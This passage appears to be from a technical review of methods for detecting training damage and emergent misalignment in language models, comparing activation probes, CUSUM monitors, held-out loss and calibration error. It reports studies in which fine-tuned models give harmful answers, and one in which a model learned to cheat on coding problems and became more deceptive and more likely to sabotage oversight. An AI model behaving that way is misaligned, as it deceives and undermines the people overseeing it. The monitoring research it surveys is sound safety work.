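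A monitor could get around this by treating a large change in either direction as a sign of damage. To test that idea, Wang first trained three healthy models for 300 steps, each with a different random seed. Wang then started four 600-step runs, called branches, from each checkpoint. One stayed healthy, one used the high learning rate, and one used the eight repeated examples. The fourth moved to a new domain, the GSM8K math problems, at eight times the normal learning rate. The four branches from each checkpoint start with the same weights, so any difference between them must come from what happened after the split.

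The new domain is the most realistic of the three. The model's loss on held-out math problems fell from 1.40 to 1.10, but its loss on general instructions rose from 2.58 to 2.98. A developer would want to know about that increase even though training was achieving its aim.

### How a cumulative-sum detector works

Wang measured the activations every 10 steps. Single readings are noisy, so the monitor uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM), a standard method for detecting a change in a stream of measurements. It first expresses each reading as $z_t$, the number of standard deviations above the healthy average. It then keeps a running total:

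$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

Subtracting the allowance $k$, here 0.5, from each reading keeps small random deviations from accumulating. The total can't drop below zero, so a long healthy stretch doesn't delay a later alarm. If the readings are 0.2, 1.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.8, the total goes 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2.2 and 3.5. With a threshold of 3, the alarm goes off at the fifth reading, although no single reading was as high as 2.

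A second total uses $-z_t$ to detect falls. Wang tracked rises and falls in five measures of how the activations spread out, and raised an alarm as soon as any of the ten totals crossed its threshold. The output baseline raised an alarm when held-out loss was more than three standard deviations above its healthy average.

For each seed, Wang set all the thresholds using only the healthy branches of the other two seeds. With three seeds and three kinds of damage, this gave nine tests.

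### One lead in nine tests

The activation monitor detected the damage in all nine tests, within 60 steps of the split. But held-out loss usually showed it at least as early.

| Kind of damage | Activation alarm, steps after the split | Loss alarm, steps after the split | Activation alarm's lead over loss, by seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High learning rate | 10–20 | 10 | 0, −10, −10 |
| Repeated examples | 20–30 | 20–30 | +10, −10, 0 |
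| New domain | 20–60 | 10 | −10, −20, −50 |

The activation monitor warned first only once, leading by a single measurement interval. It also raised a false alarm in all three healthy branches, after 60, 460 and 450 steps, while held-out loss raised none. The single lead came from the same seed as the earliest false alarm. In a later, unplanned analysis, Wang measured changes from each run's own starting point, which eliminated one of the false alarms but also the lead.

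A healthy run set off an alarm even though the thresholds were very high, at 12 to 20 standard deviations, because a cumulative sum can reach them through many small deviations. Healthy runs with different seeds differed from each other by more than the normal variation within a run. In RankMe, for example, one run was a little over two standard deviations above the other two. A steady gap of that size adds nearly 2 to the total at every reading, so the total passes even a high threshold after about ten readings. Running ten tests at once makes a false alarm more likely. If each test goes off in at most 0.5% of healthy runs, the chance that any of them does is at most 5%. But with two healthy runs to calibrate on, a test's observed rate can only be 0, 50 or 100%, which can't show whether it meets the 0.5% target. Even a monitor with no false alarms in three healthy runs could have a true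 rate as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 healthy runs without an alarm.

How early an alarm seems also depends on the definition of onset. When choosing how severe the new-domain damage should be, Wang used a stricter standard, a loss at least 0.30 above that of the healthy branch with the same seed. The damaged branches reached that threshold 190 to 220 steps after the split. By this standard, the activation monitor gave more than 100 steps of warning in every new-domain test, but the loss alarm, which went off at step 10, gave at least 180.

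Held-out loss was hard to beat here because the damage was broad and sudden, and because Wang averaged the loss over about 31,000 tokens, which removed nearly all the noise. It would be much less sensitive to an error in one fact. If the loss on a single token rose by 3, the average would rise by only about 0.0001, a hundredth of the normal variation. An internal margin between Canberra and Sydney might well detect that change before held-out loss did, but so might the output margin on the same question. Wang's result is good evidence against using rank as an early warning for general damage in a small model. It is much weaker evidence about truth probes, and it can't show whether rank would have given earlier warning than expected calibration error, which Wang did not measure.

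### Different doses of bad data

Internal signals look more promising for emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could make it behave harmfully on unrelated questions. In later studies, the bad examples are often just incorrect answers, such as wrong medical advice. However, researchers measure the resulting harmful behavior, not lost knowledge.

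In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find features in GPT-4o that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. One of them, which they call the toxic persona, responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers.

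The OpenAI team then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad data. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active when 5% of the examples were bad, although those models scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

The 5% and 25% figures are shares of bad data in the training set, so they don't show how much earlier the feature would give warning during a run. Each data point comes from a separate model that had finished training. A model trained on 5% bad data might never become misaligned, however long training continued, and in that case the raised feature would be a false alarm. Measuring the lead time would require tracking the feature and the behavior across successive checkpoints of a run with, say, 25% bad data. The team also chose the feature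 by studying models that were already misaligned, so a developer facing a new kind of damage would not know to look for it.

The output test, which used 44 prompts, was also fairly insensitive. If 1% of a model's answers were harmful, a test with one answer per prompt would have a 64% chance of finding none of them. Broader output testing can detect changes that a single test misses. In a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, the toxic persona feature was more active even though the model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other output tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

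Smaller Llama models show a similar gap, but its size depends on the questions used to test them. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad medical advice, the activations of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B shifted 28% as far from a healthy model's as they did when all of it was bad. AI judges reading the models' answers to one set of open-ended questions found little bad behavior until the data was 100% bad. With questions optimized to bring out bad behavior, they began to find it at 50%. Better questions narrowed the gap, and measuring the probability of a harmful answer, instead of waiting for the model to write one, might narrow it further. Harmless fine-tuning also shifts activations, so a shift alone doesn't show that a model has been damaged.

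Neither experiment tracked calibration error. It would be interesting to know whether it also rises at a 5% dose, since the bad medical answers conflict with correct ones the model has already learned.

### Following misalignment from checkpoint to checkpoint

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing timing data. The researchers fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and compared an activation monitor with the models' behavior every 10 steps.

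The monitor uses directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. To find each direction, the researchers gave the original model system prompts that expressed the trait and others that contradicted it, then subtracted the average activations. At every checkpoint they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation $\bar h$ had moved along each direction $d_t$ since the start of fine-tuning:

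$$\Delta s_t = (\bar h_{\text{checkpoint}} - \bar h_{\text{start}}) \cdot d_t$$

For each model, they then fitted a predictor that uses the seven shifts to estimate the share of misaligned answers. They trained it on runs on four datasets and tested it on runs on three others. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to a set of 72 questions were misaligned.

The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.989. Training loss missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints.

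The monitor added almost no advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came early in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and late in 4. The median lead was zero and the mean was 0.4 steps. Nghiem and colleagues say the monitor is valuable because it screens with little compute, not because it gives advance notice. The five false alarms were harmless because they all came in runs that later became dangerous. There were none in the 12 runs that stayed safe, but those runs all used the same dataset.

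Nghiem's team trained their predictor to match the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, which may explain much of this. Even a perfect predictor would then raise the alarm exactly at the onset. De Negri and colleagues trained their probes to fire before the onset, and got leads in two of three models. Nghiem's team could refit the same seven shifts to predict misalignment 20 or 30 steps later. If activations change before behavior, the refitted predictor should show a positive lead.

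The onset is also uncertain. With 72 answers, crossing the 6% line takes about five misaligned ones, and a model whose true rate is 6% will often produce two more or two fewer by chance. A gap of one checkpoint between the alarm and the onset could therefore be due to chance, whichever came first. A larger set of answers would locate the onset more precisely, but it could also reveal the first rise in misalignment sooner, which would make it harder for the monitor to give an earlier warning. The baselines did not include calibration error.

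They compared their monitor with a persona vector, a single direction for evil character found with a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. The persona vector missed 3.7% of the dangerous checkpoints but flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. Some of those flags may have come shortly before a run became dangerous, so the persona vector might have given earlier warning than their monitor, but with many more false alarms.

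In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned each model on advice about extreme sports, once with dangerous answers and once with harmless answers to the same prompts. In Llama, the harmless data moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous data did, but in all four models the misalignment rate after harmless training stayed below 0.5%. An alarm based only on the size of the shift could therefore easily have gone off during harmless training. The pattern across the seven traits separated the two cases much better, though the monitor often needed refitting for new models or training methods.

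Monitoring a fixed set of directions also risks missing misalignment that develops through others. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified features that control emergent misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B and penalized increases in those features during fine-tuning. This cut misalignment by about 93% across six kinds of bad data, but misalignment returned when training went on for much longer, apparently through other features or layers. A monitor that tracked only the original features might have shown little change. The penalty itself pushed the model toward other routes, so the problem should be smaller if developers only observe the features, but it would matter a great deal if they also trained against the monitor's readings.

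### Outputs that change first

Some output measures change well before others, so the choice of baseline matters. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on medical and math data with different amounts of harmful material and tested it every two steps. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making up facts) and for malicious behavior.

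On medical data, hallucination rose from step 2, while malicious behavior began at steps 14 to 16. This order seems well supported, but the reported length of the lead does not. *Emergent Misalignment* puts the lead at 18 to 22 checkpoints, which would be 36 to 44 steps at two steps per checkpoint. The onsets are only 12 to 14 steps apart, and malicious behavior had already reached scores of 31 and 47 by step 20.

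On math data, the hallucination score rose above 60 while the malicious score stayed below 1. As a predictor of malicious behavior, the hallucination score therefore gave a false alarm in one of the two domains. Park and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that hallucination appears first because it only requires weakening habits instilled by later training, whereas malice requires a change of character.

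For someone who cares about correct answers, hallucination is already the failure that a warning should precede. An activation signal that appeared at step 10 of the medical runs would have come before the malicious behavior but after the made-up facts. It is also unclear whether the persona features would have signaled a problem before factual errors appeared, because the OpenAI team compared them with a test that deliberately counts only malicious, illegal or unethical answers. Answers to simple factual questions might have changed at lower doses of bad advice. Park and colleagues did not measure activations or calibration error, so their study can't show which of these would have come first.

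*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes an agent whose number of turns per task rose sharply about 15 training steps before its reward collapsed. It recommends, only as a rule of thumb, raising an alarm when the number of turns passes about 1.5 times its usual level. This requires no extra data, since the training program already has the agent's transcripts. As with hallucination, the measure gave earlier warning than another output, in this case the reward.

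Besides outputs and activations, developers can monitor the gradient, which indicates how the weights should change at each training step to fit the current examples. Its length shows how strongly those examples push the weights to change. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Arnold and Lörch found in 2025 that this length peaked well before the model's behavior changed during fine-tuning that produced misalignment. Most training programs already compute it, so an activation monitor should have to outperform it too. However, developers can recognize a peak only after the length starts to fall, so they would lose some of the warning time before they could act.

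### How much a lead is worth

The value of an early warning depends on how much would be lost if it came late. *What Broke & Why* advises developers to save a checkpoint as soon as the alarm goes off, then lower the learning rate or take other steps to stabilize training. If they already save checkpoints regularly, a late alarm means losing only the training since the last good checkpoint.

In short fine-tuning runs, developers may lose little by detecting a problem late. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models every 5 steps during 40 steps of training on insecure code. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared, so a developer could return to the last safe checkpoint and keep most of what the model had learned. The method uses only output tests, and it worked in four families of models. Early warning matters more in pretraining, where going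 back a few thousand steps can waste a lot of computing time and nobody may run the right output test until much later.

Even if an internal signal shows damage no earlier than outputs do when both are measured at the same checkpoint, it can give earlier warning in practice if it takes less compute and so can be checked more often. Suppose a developer has enough compute to generate and grade answers only every 100 steps, but can run an activation monitor every 10. If damage begins at a random moment, the graded answers will reveal it after 50 steps on average and the monitor after 5. This is probably the best argument for the monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built, which needs only one pass through each of its 115 prompts once it has been calibrated. But the argument applies only when the alternative is an output test that takes a lot of compute. Held-out loss and calibration error on multiple-choice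 questions also need only a single pass through each text, so a developer could check either as often as a probe.

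## When does a probe reading mislead?

Frequent probe readings are useful only if the developer interprets them correctly. A probe's score can fall because the activations have shifted, even though the model has lost no knowledge. The score can also stay high because the probe responds to certain words, or because it picks up information that has no effect on the model's answer. Researchers have developed checks for most of these problems, but some of the checks can also mislead.

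### What the probe learns by itself

Part of a probe's score may come from memorization. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring that part with a control task, which keeps the inputs but replaces the labels with arbitrary ones. Their main example was grammar in ELMo, an early language model. In the real task, a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. In the control task, every word gets a random category and keeps it wherever it appears. Grammar is no help here, so a probe can do well only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

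$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% accurate on a control task with arbitrary labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A more complex probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The complex probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but that score is weak evidence about what the activations encode, because the probe learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones.

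The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognize in the first layer. Similarly, a truth probe might improve from one training checkpoint to the next only because the names in the statements have become easier to recognize.

A control has to test for the shortcut the researcher is worried about. For statements about capitals, giving each statement its own random label would be useless, because every probe would score about 50% on new statements. Giving each city a random label would work better. For example, every statement that mentions Sydney could be labeled "true" and every statement that mentions Canberra "false", regardless of what else it says. A high score would then show that the probe can succeed by recognizing cities.

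*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes beat their controls, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

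Control tasks are based on the assumption that the activations contain nothing that helps a probe predict the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption because its method scored 74% on random labels, even though other tests suggested that the method added little knowledge of its own. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt a probe's result, but it doesn't prove that the probe learned the task entirely on its own.

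### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Even a highly selective probe may find information that the model does not use. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests for this by removing a property from a model's activations and measuring how the model's predictions change. The procedure fits a probe, deletes the directions the probe relies on, fits a new probe to what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing. The control deletes the same number of random directions.

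They applied this to the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and checked how often the model could still identify each word in a sentence.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the most common label | Words identified, unmodified | Words identified, property removed | Words identified, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 categories) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
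| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could easily find where phrases start, but removing that information from BERT did not hurt its performance, perhaps because earlier layers had already used it. Removing information about grammatical relations hurt performance severely, and Elazar and colleagues conclude that the model needs this information. That result is hard to interpret, because the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting random directions did nearly as much harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the harm from removal. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) finds that two newer procedures remove information more precisely.

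Many studies delete only the direction their probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses a two-number example to show how this can leave the information in place. Suppose an activation stores the same answer $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new one can still read $y$ from the second number. The model's answers will get worse if its later layers use the first number and stay the same if they use the second. Either way, the experiment hasn't shown how the model would answer without the information.

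Jiang found the same thing in small models trained on tasks such as counting brackets. After the deletion, a new probe almost always recovered the original accuracy. Jiang then repeated the deletion until linear probes failed or a fixed limit was reached. Two small pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task, but less than 3% when Jiang deleted the same number of random directions. Some of the activations involved had seemed unimportant in the single-direction test.

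Deleting the direction a truth probe finds may not remove the information from the model. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a new probe could still decode the truth almost perfectly at one layer after the deletion, so the paper draws no conclusion from the model's unchanged behavior. A researcher who deletes a "Canberra" direction and sees no change in the output margin should therefore fit a new probe before concluding that the model doesn't use that knowledge.

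The directions that most affect a probe's reading may also affect the model's output less than other directions do. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed sparse-autoencoder features from a model's activations. Removing the features most closely aligned with the probe changed the probe's reading more than removing features that the model also used, but it changed the model's output much less.

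Information that the model ignores when it answers could still serve as a warning signal if it reliably changed before the damage appeared. Its usefulness would then depend on showing that it predicts the damage, and a probe that detects a problem very well can still fail to do that.

### Detecting an error without predicting failure

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and planted a wrong result in an earlier step, as though the model had made the mistake itself. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. In all five variants, a linear probe distinguished corrupted contexts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. But among the corrupted problems, the probe's score did not predict which ones the model would then get wrong because of the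 error, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53, about the same as guessing.

The detection result held up in two further checks. Keeping all versions of a problem on the same side of the train-test split changed AUROC by at most 0.003, and probes still scored above 0.91 on a kind of error absent from their training data. But most of the signal was present after the first layer, which seems too early for a model to have checked the arithmetic, so the probe may be detecting something about how the planted errors are written.

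The failure result is less precise than it looks. The reported percentages suggest about 86 problems per condition, and the models solved at most 31% of them even in clean contexts, so at most about 27 answers could change from right to wrong. So few cases can rule out a predictor near 0.98, but not a modest one.

How Goel and colleagues trained the probe may explain much of the gap. They trained it to separate corrupted contexts from clean ones, then compared its scores only among corrupted contexts, which all have the same label. That training would not lead the probe to rank corrupted contexts by what happens next. A probe trained directly on the outcome might do better, as De Negri and colleagues' repetition probes suggest.

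A probe for training damage might correctly detect that "Sydney" is present as a rival to "Canberra" in a model's activations without showing whether the model's answer will ever change. To predict that, a researcher would need training runs in which some planted errors eventually change the answer and others don't, and would have to train the probe to distinguish the two kinds of error.

*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, presented at ICML 2026) found a similar gap for harmful behavior. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations revealed the subject area of a prompt almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model would do next reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area and tested on another gave no benefit in five of six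 pairings.

In another test, they found a direction in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version from the original. They then gave the model the beginnings of unsafe responses. The model continued them in 342 cases, and the direction flagged none of these. It distinguished the two versions of the model but did not detect when the model would misbehave. A probe fitted to separate early checkpoints from late ones could easily have the same flaw.

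### Cues in the text

Some probes succeed because the two groups of examples use different words. In Olmo 3 7B, difference-of-means directions separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of about 0.9 at the start of pretraining, before the model could have learned anything about harm. Even a network with random weights carries information about its input words into later layers, so a probe can use any difference in vocabulary.

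Rewording the test requests lowered the early AUROC to between 0.6 and 0.8. The AUROC then rose over training, with some abrupt jumps. Sentence structure also provided cues. When the harmless requests in another test were copies of harmful ones with only the harmful content replaced, the untrained model scored closer to chance. Paraphrasing those harmless requests made their structure differ from the harmful ones again and raised some of the early scores.

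Anyone with a full series of checkpoints already has a good baseline, because the series includes the untrained model. If a probe does well there, it doesn't need anything that the model learned. (Text-based baselines serve the same purpose, like the visible features that beat a probe on written conclusions.)

Word cues can also distort the apparent order in which a model learns things. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) fitted four kinds of probe to 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B. The table shows the training step at which each probe's average accuracy first reached 70%, alongside the accuracy of a classifier that uses only which words a sentence contains.

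| What the probe distinguishes | Word-only classifier | Probe reaches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Moral from neutral, by one loaded word | 86% | Step 1,000 |
| Positive from negative, by one adjective | 80% | Step 2,000 |
| Moral from immoral, by context | 63% | Step 5,000 |
| Grammatical from ungrammatical | 59% | Step 6,000 |

The probe succeeded earlier when the sentences were easier to sort by their words alone. The moral-word probe had mostly picked up vocabulary, so a researcher who compared only that probe with the model's answers to moral questions might mistakenly conclude that moral knowledge becomes readable long before the model can use it.

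Holding out a whole type of sentence is a stricter test. In the context dataset, some sentences depend on a motive, such as lying to protect someone or to humiliate them. Others depend on a role, such as a judge freeing an innocent or a guilty prisoner. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three types and tested them on a fourth that shared almost none of the deciding words. On the finished model, the probes were 85% accurate on average, compared with 60% for the word-only classifier. Researchers could test a truth probe in a similar way by training it on statements about capitals and testing it on statements about authors.

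### Fixed and refitted probes

Activations change throughout training, so a researcher has to decide whether to keep one probe or fit a new one at each checkpoint. Suppose that at one checkpoint true statements lie 3 units from false ones along the direction (1, 0). Further training rotates the activations so that the same gap lies along (0.6, 0.8). A probe fixed at the first checkpoint measures only 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 units. This 40% drop looks like damage, but true and false statements are as far apart as before, and a refitted probe would measure all 3 units.

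Fine-tuning a model often makes existing probes less accurate. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) fitted linear probes to Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, updated the models in 12 ways, and tested the old probes on the new activations. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, caused such a drop in 1 to 3% of cases. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes for refusal were the least fragile.

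The information was usually still in the model. In the cases Duan checked, refitting the probe to the updated model typically recovered about 98% of the lost performance.

Some probes can remain predictive on much later checkpoints, though. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes at early pretraining checkpoints of Apertus 8B to predict whether the model would solve a task. A probe from step 400,000 still had an AUROC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. With a different design, which adds small trainable weights to the model, AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints.

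A probe's reliability also depends on the token position it reads. Laubrock found that probes for AI-written text transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss when they read activations within the text. At the final position, where the model prepares its answer, even probes fitted and tested on the same version of the model often did worse after post-training. A fixed probe on a statement's own tokens may therefore stay accurate for longer, but it could miss damage that occurs only where the model forms its answer.

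*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compared fixed and refitted probes on a version of Olmo 3 7B over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. Each prompt assigned tasks to several named entities, added distracting text and asked for one entity's task. A probe fixed at the start fell from 86.4% to 71.4% accuracy, while probes refitted along the way fell to 79.2%, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The other half might be lost information, but Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the comparison can't separate the two causes cleanly.

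The paper's interpretation is also inconsistent. The model's own accuracy on prompts with ten assignments fell from 59% to 51%. In one part of the paper, the refitted probe shows no trend, which would suggest that the model kept information it had stopped using. In another, the same kind of probe declines significantly, which would suggest that the model lost the information. The difference might come from the number of assignments or the method of fitting the probes.

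Refitting can also mislead, because the probe can learn the task again from new labels at every checkpoint. As one cue fades, the probe can switch to another, such as a familiar name or how recently the model learned a fact. Its accuracy could then hold steady while the original knowledge weakens. Running the control task at every checkpoint would help, since a probe that relies more on memorization should become less selective.

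Some methods also update a probe without new labels. Duan runs the same unlabeled prompts through both versions of the model, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the result. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead describes each activation by its similarity to a set of reference examples. With this method, the average drop after fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B was at most 1.2 points, compared with 8.1 points for standard probes after one of the same updates.

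These repairs suit a probe that screens user requests, but they could hide the changes that a damage monitor is meant to detect. Suppose the prompts used to fit Duan's map include "The capital of Australia is Sydney." If fine-tuning has made this statement look true inside the model, the map may make it look false again, and the old probe would show no change. Fitting the map on unrelated text should reduce this risk.

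| Design | A falling score may come from | A steady score may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probe | Lost knowledge or shifted activations | Changes in directions that the probe doesn't read |
| Refitted probe | Lost knowledge or a poorer fit | Weakening that the new probe makes up for |
| Fixed probe with realigned activations | Lost knowledge or imperfect realignment | Damage that the realignment has reversed |

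Running a fixed and a refitted probe together is more informative than running either alone. If only the fixed probe's score drops, the activations have probably shifted. If both scores drop while scores on unrelated reference questions don't, training has more likely damaged the model's knowledge of the tested facts. All of these designs assume that the probe isn't used in training, because a probe can't be trusted once training rewards the model for producing particular readings.

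### When most facts stay the same

Most of a model's answers stay right or stay wrong between neighboring checkpoints. A monitor can therefore look accurate overall while missing the few answers that change, which are the ones that matter for early warning.

*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, published in September 2026, measures this problem for confidence estimates. Its trained predictors are small sets of extra weights that make a model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They aren't linear probes, but the same problem arises when they are fitted at early checkpoints and used at later ones. The researchers collected questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another incorrectly, then tested whether the correct answer received the higher confidence.

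One baseline reused the confidence values from an early checkpoint for all the later ones. It had no information about the later models, yet its AUROC over all TriviaQA questions was 0.83 to 0.85, because hard questions mostly stay hard. On the questions whose answers had changed, its AUROC was exactly 0.5, since it gave each question's right and wrong answers the same confidence. Part of the durable Apertus probe's success may also come from recognizing hard questions.

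More serious methods also did worse on the changed facts. On Jeopardy questions, the probability that the open model Marin 8B gave to its own answer had an overall AUROC of 0.886, close to the 0.890 of a predictor fitted to the later checkpoints themselves. On the changed facts, the two scored 0.760 and 0.825. Always trusting the later checkpoint scored 0.735, so the model's own probability was only slightly better than that simple rule.

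A good overall ECE can hide the same weakness on the facts that changed. Two predictors, fitted in different ways to the later checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, had almost equal ECE over all the TriviaQA questions, at 0.032 and 0.035. On the changed facts, their ECE was 0.061 and 0.104, after an adjustment to account for exactly one of the two answers being right. The evidence about ECE is narrower than the evidence about AUROC, because the main comparison with predictors fitted at early checkpoints uses AUROC.

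Fitting one predictor to several early checkpoints raised the AUROC on changed facts from 0.642 to 0.806 for Marin 8B on TriviaQA, but made no difference for Olmo 3 7B. Predictors also transferred better to later checkpoints than to earlier ones. One fitted 10% of the way through Olmo 3 7B's pretraining had an overall AUROC of 0.870 at the end, while one fitted at the end had an AUROC of 0.671 at the 10% point. This is encouraging for monitoring, because a monitor has to work on checkpoints later than those it was fitted to.

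A test of damage should count the facts a model loses separately from those it gains. Gains are much more common during pretraining, so a predictor that mostly detects them could score well across all changed facts. The test should also use the question format that users depend on.

### When accuracy reaches its ceiling

Once a probe classifies nearly every test statement correctly, its accuracy can't show whether true and false statements are moving closer together. Reblitz-Richardson tried to measure this by adding random noise to the test activations. The critical noise of a layer is the lowest noise level $\sigma$ at which the probe's accuracy drops below 60%:

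$$\sigma^*_\ell = \min\{\sigma : \text{accuracy of the probe on } h_\ell + \varepsilon < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

A low critical noise value means that the distinction is fragile. For the moral-word probe on OLMo-2 1B, accuracy stayed at about 95% from step 4,000 to step 36,000, while the average critical noise fell from 10.0 to 6.1 overall and from 10.0 to 1.8 in the early layers.

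Reblitz-Richardson also fine-tuned an early checkpoint separately on three texts. Final probe accuracy was 74 to 75% in all three cases, but average critical noise was 5.6 after training on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong," 6.9 after a text by Darwin, and 7.4 after fables and fairy tales.

This is fairly weak evidence that robustness itself changed. The noise has the same absolute size at every checkpoint, but the size of the activations may vary. If training halved all the activations, the gap between true and false statements would also halve, and the same noise would disrupt the probe more even though the relative positions were unchanged. Reblitz-Richardson argues that the scale is fixed within a given layer and checkpoint, but the main finding compares different layers and checkpoints. Dividing the noise by the typical size of the activations would help. The test also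 used only five noise levels, each about three times the one before, so a small change can move a layer down a whole level.

The study is also small. One author ran it on a laptop, mostly with the 1-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model showed a similar difference between early and late layers at five checkpoints, but its average critical noise rose and then held steady instead of declining over training as it did in the smaller model.

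Even if the decline is real, it occurred during ordinary pretraining, so an alarm based on it would have gone off in a healthy run. Tracking normalized internal margins is still useful because they can keep changing after accuracy levels off, and they show which facts have weakened.

### What each measure costs

Calibration error is much easier to measure than a trustworthy internal margin, mainly because it needs less access and fewer checks.

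| | ECE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Output probabilities | Weights or saved activations |
| Labels | Correct answers to the test questions | Labeled examples for fitting, choosing a layer and testing |
| Work at each checkpoint | Run the questions and compare confidence with accuracy | Run the examples, then refit or check the probe |
| Main checks | Enough answers per bin, a fixed starting temperature | Control task, reworded tests, reference questions, output baseline |

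An outside auditor can measure ECE through an online service that returns probabilities, but can't fit a probe without access to the activations. A developer has access to both the probabilities and the activations.

Computing time is a minor obstacle for small models. Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, which included dozens of checkpoints, took about six hours on a laptop. Activations also need little storage. With 1,000 statements and 4,096 numbers per activation, one layer takes about 8 megabytes at two bytes per number.

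Labeling can take more work, depending on what the probe predicts. Fixed statements such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" need labels only once. If the probe instead predicts whether the model's own free-form answers are correct, someone has to grade new answers at every checkpoint. Computing ECE also requires this repeated grading for free-form answers, but not for multiple-choice questions.

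Most of the effort goes into designing controls that fit the facts in question and learning how the probe behaves when nothing is wrong. A fixed probe's readings can drift during healthy fine-tuning, so the developer needs healthy runs on similar data to know how much drift to expect. Interpreting expected calibration error (ECE) also requires healthy runs, because confidence can rise when the model trains on correct, familiar material, but it doesn't require separating a change in the model from a change in how well the probe fits the model.
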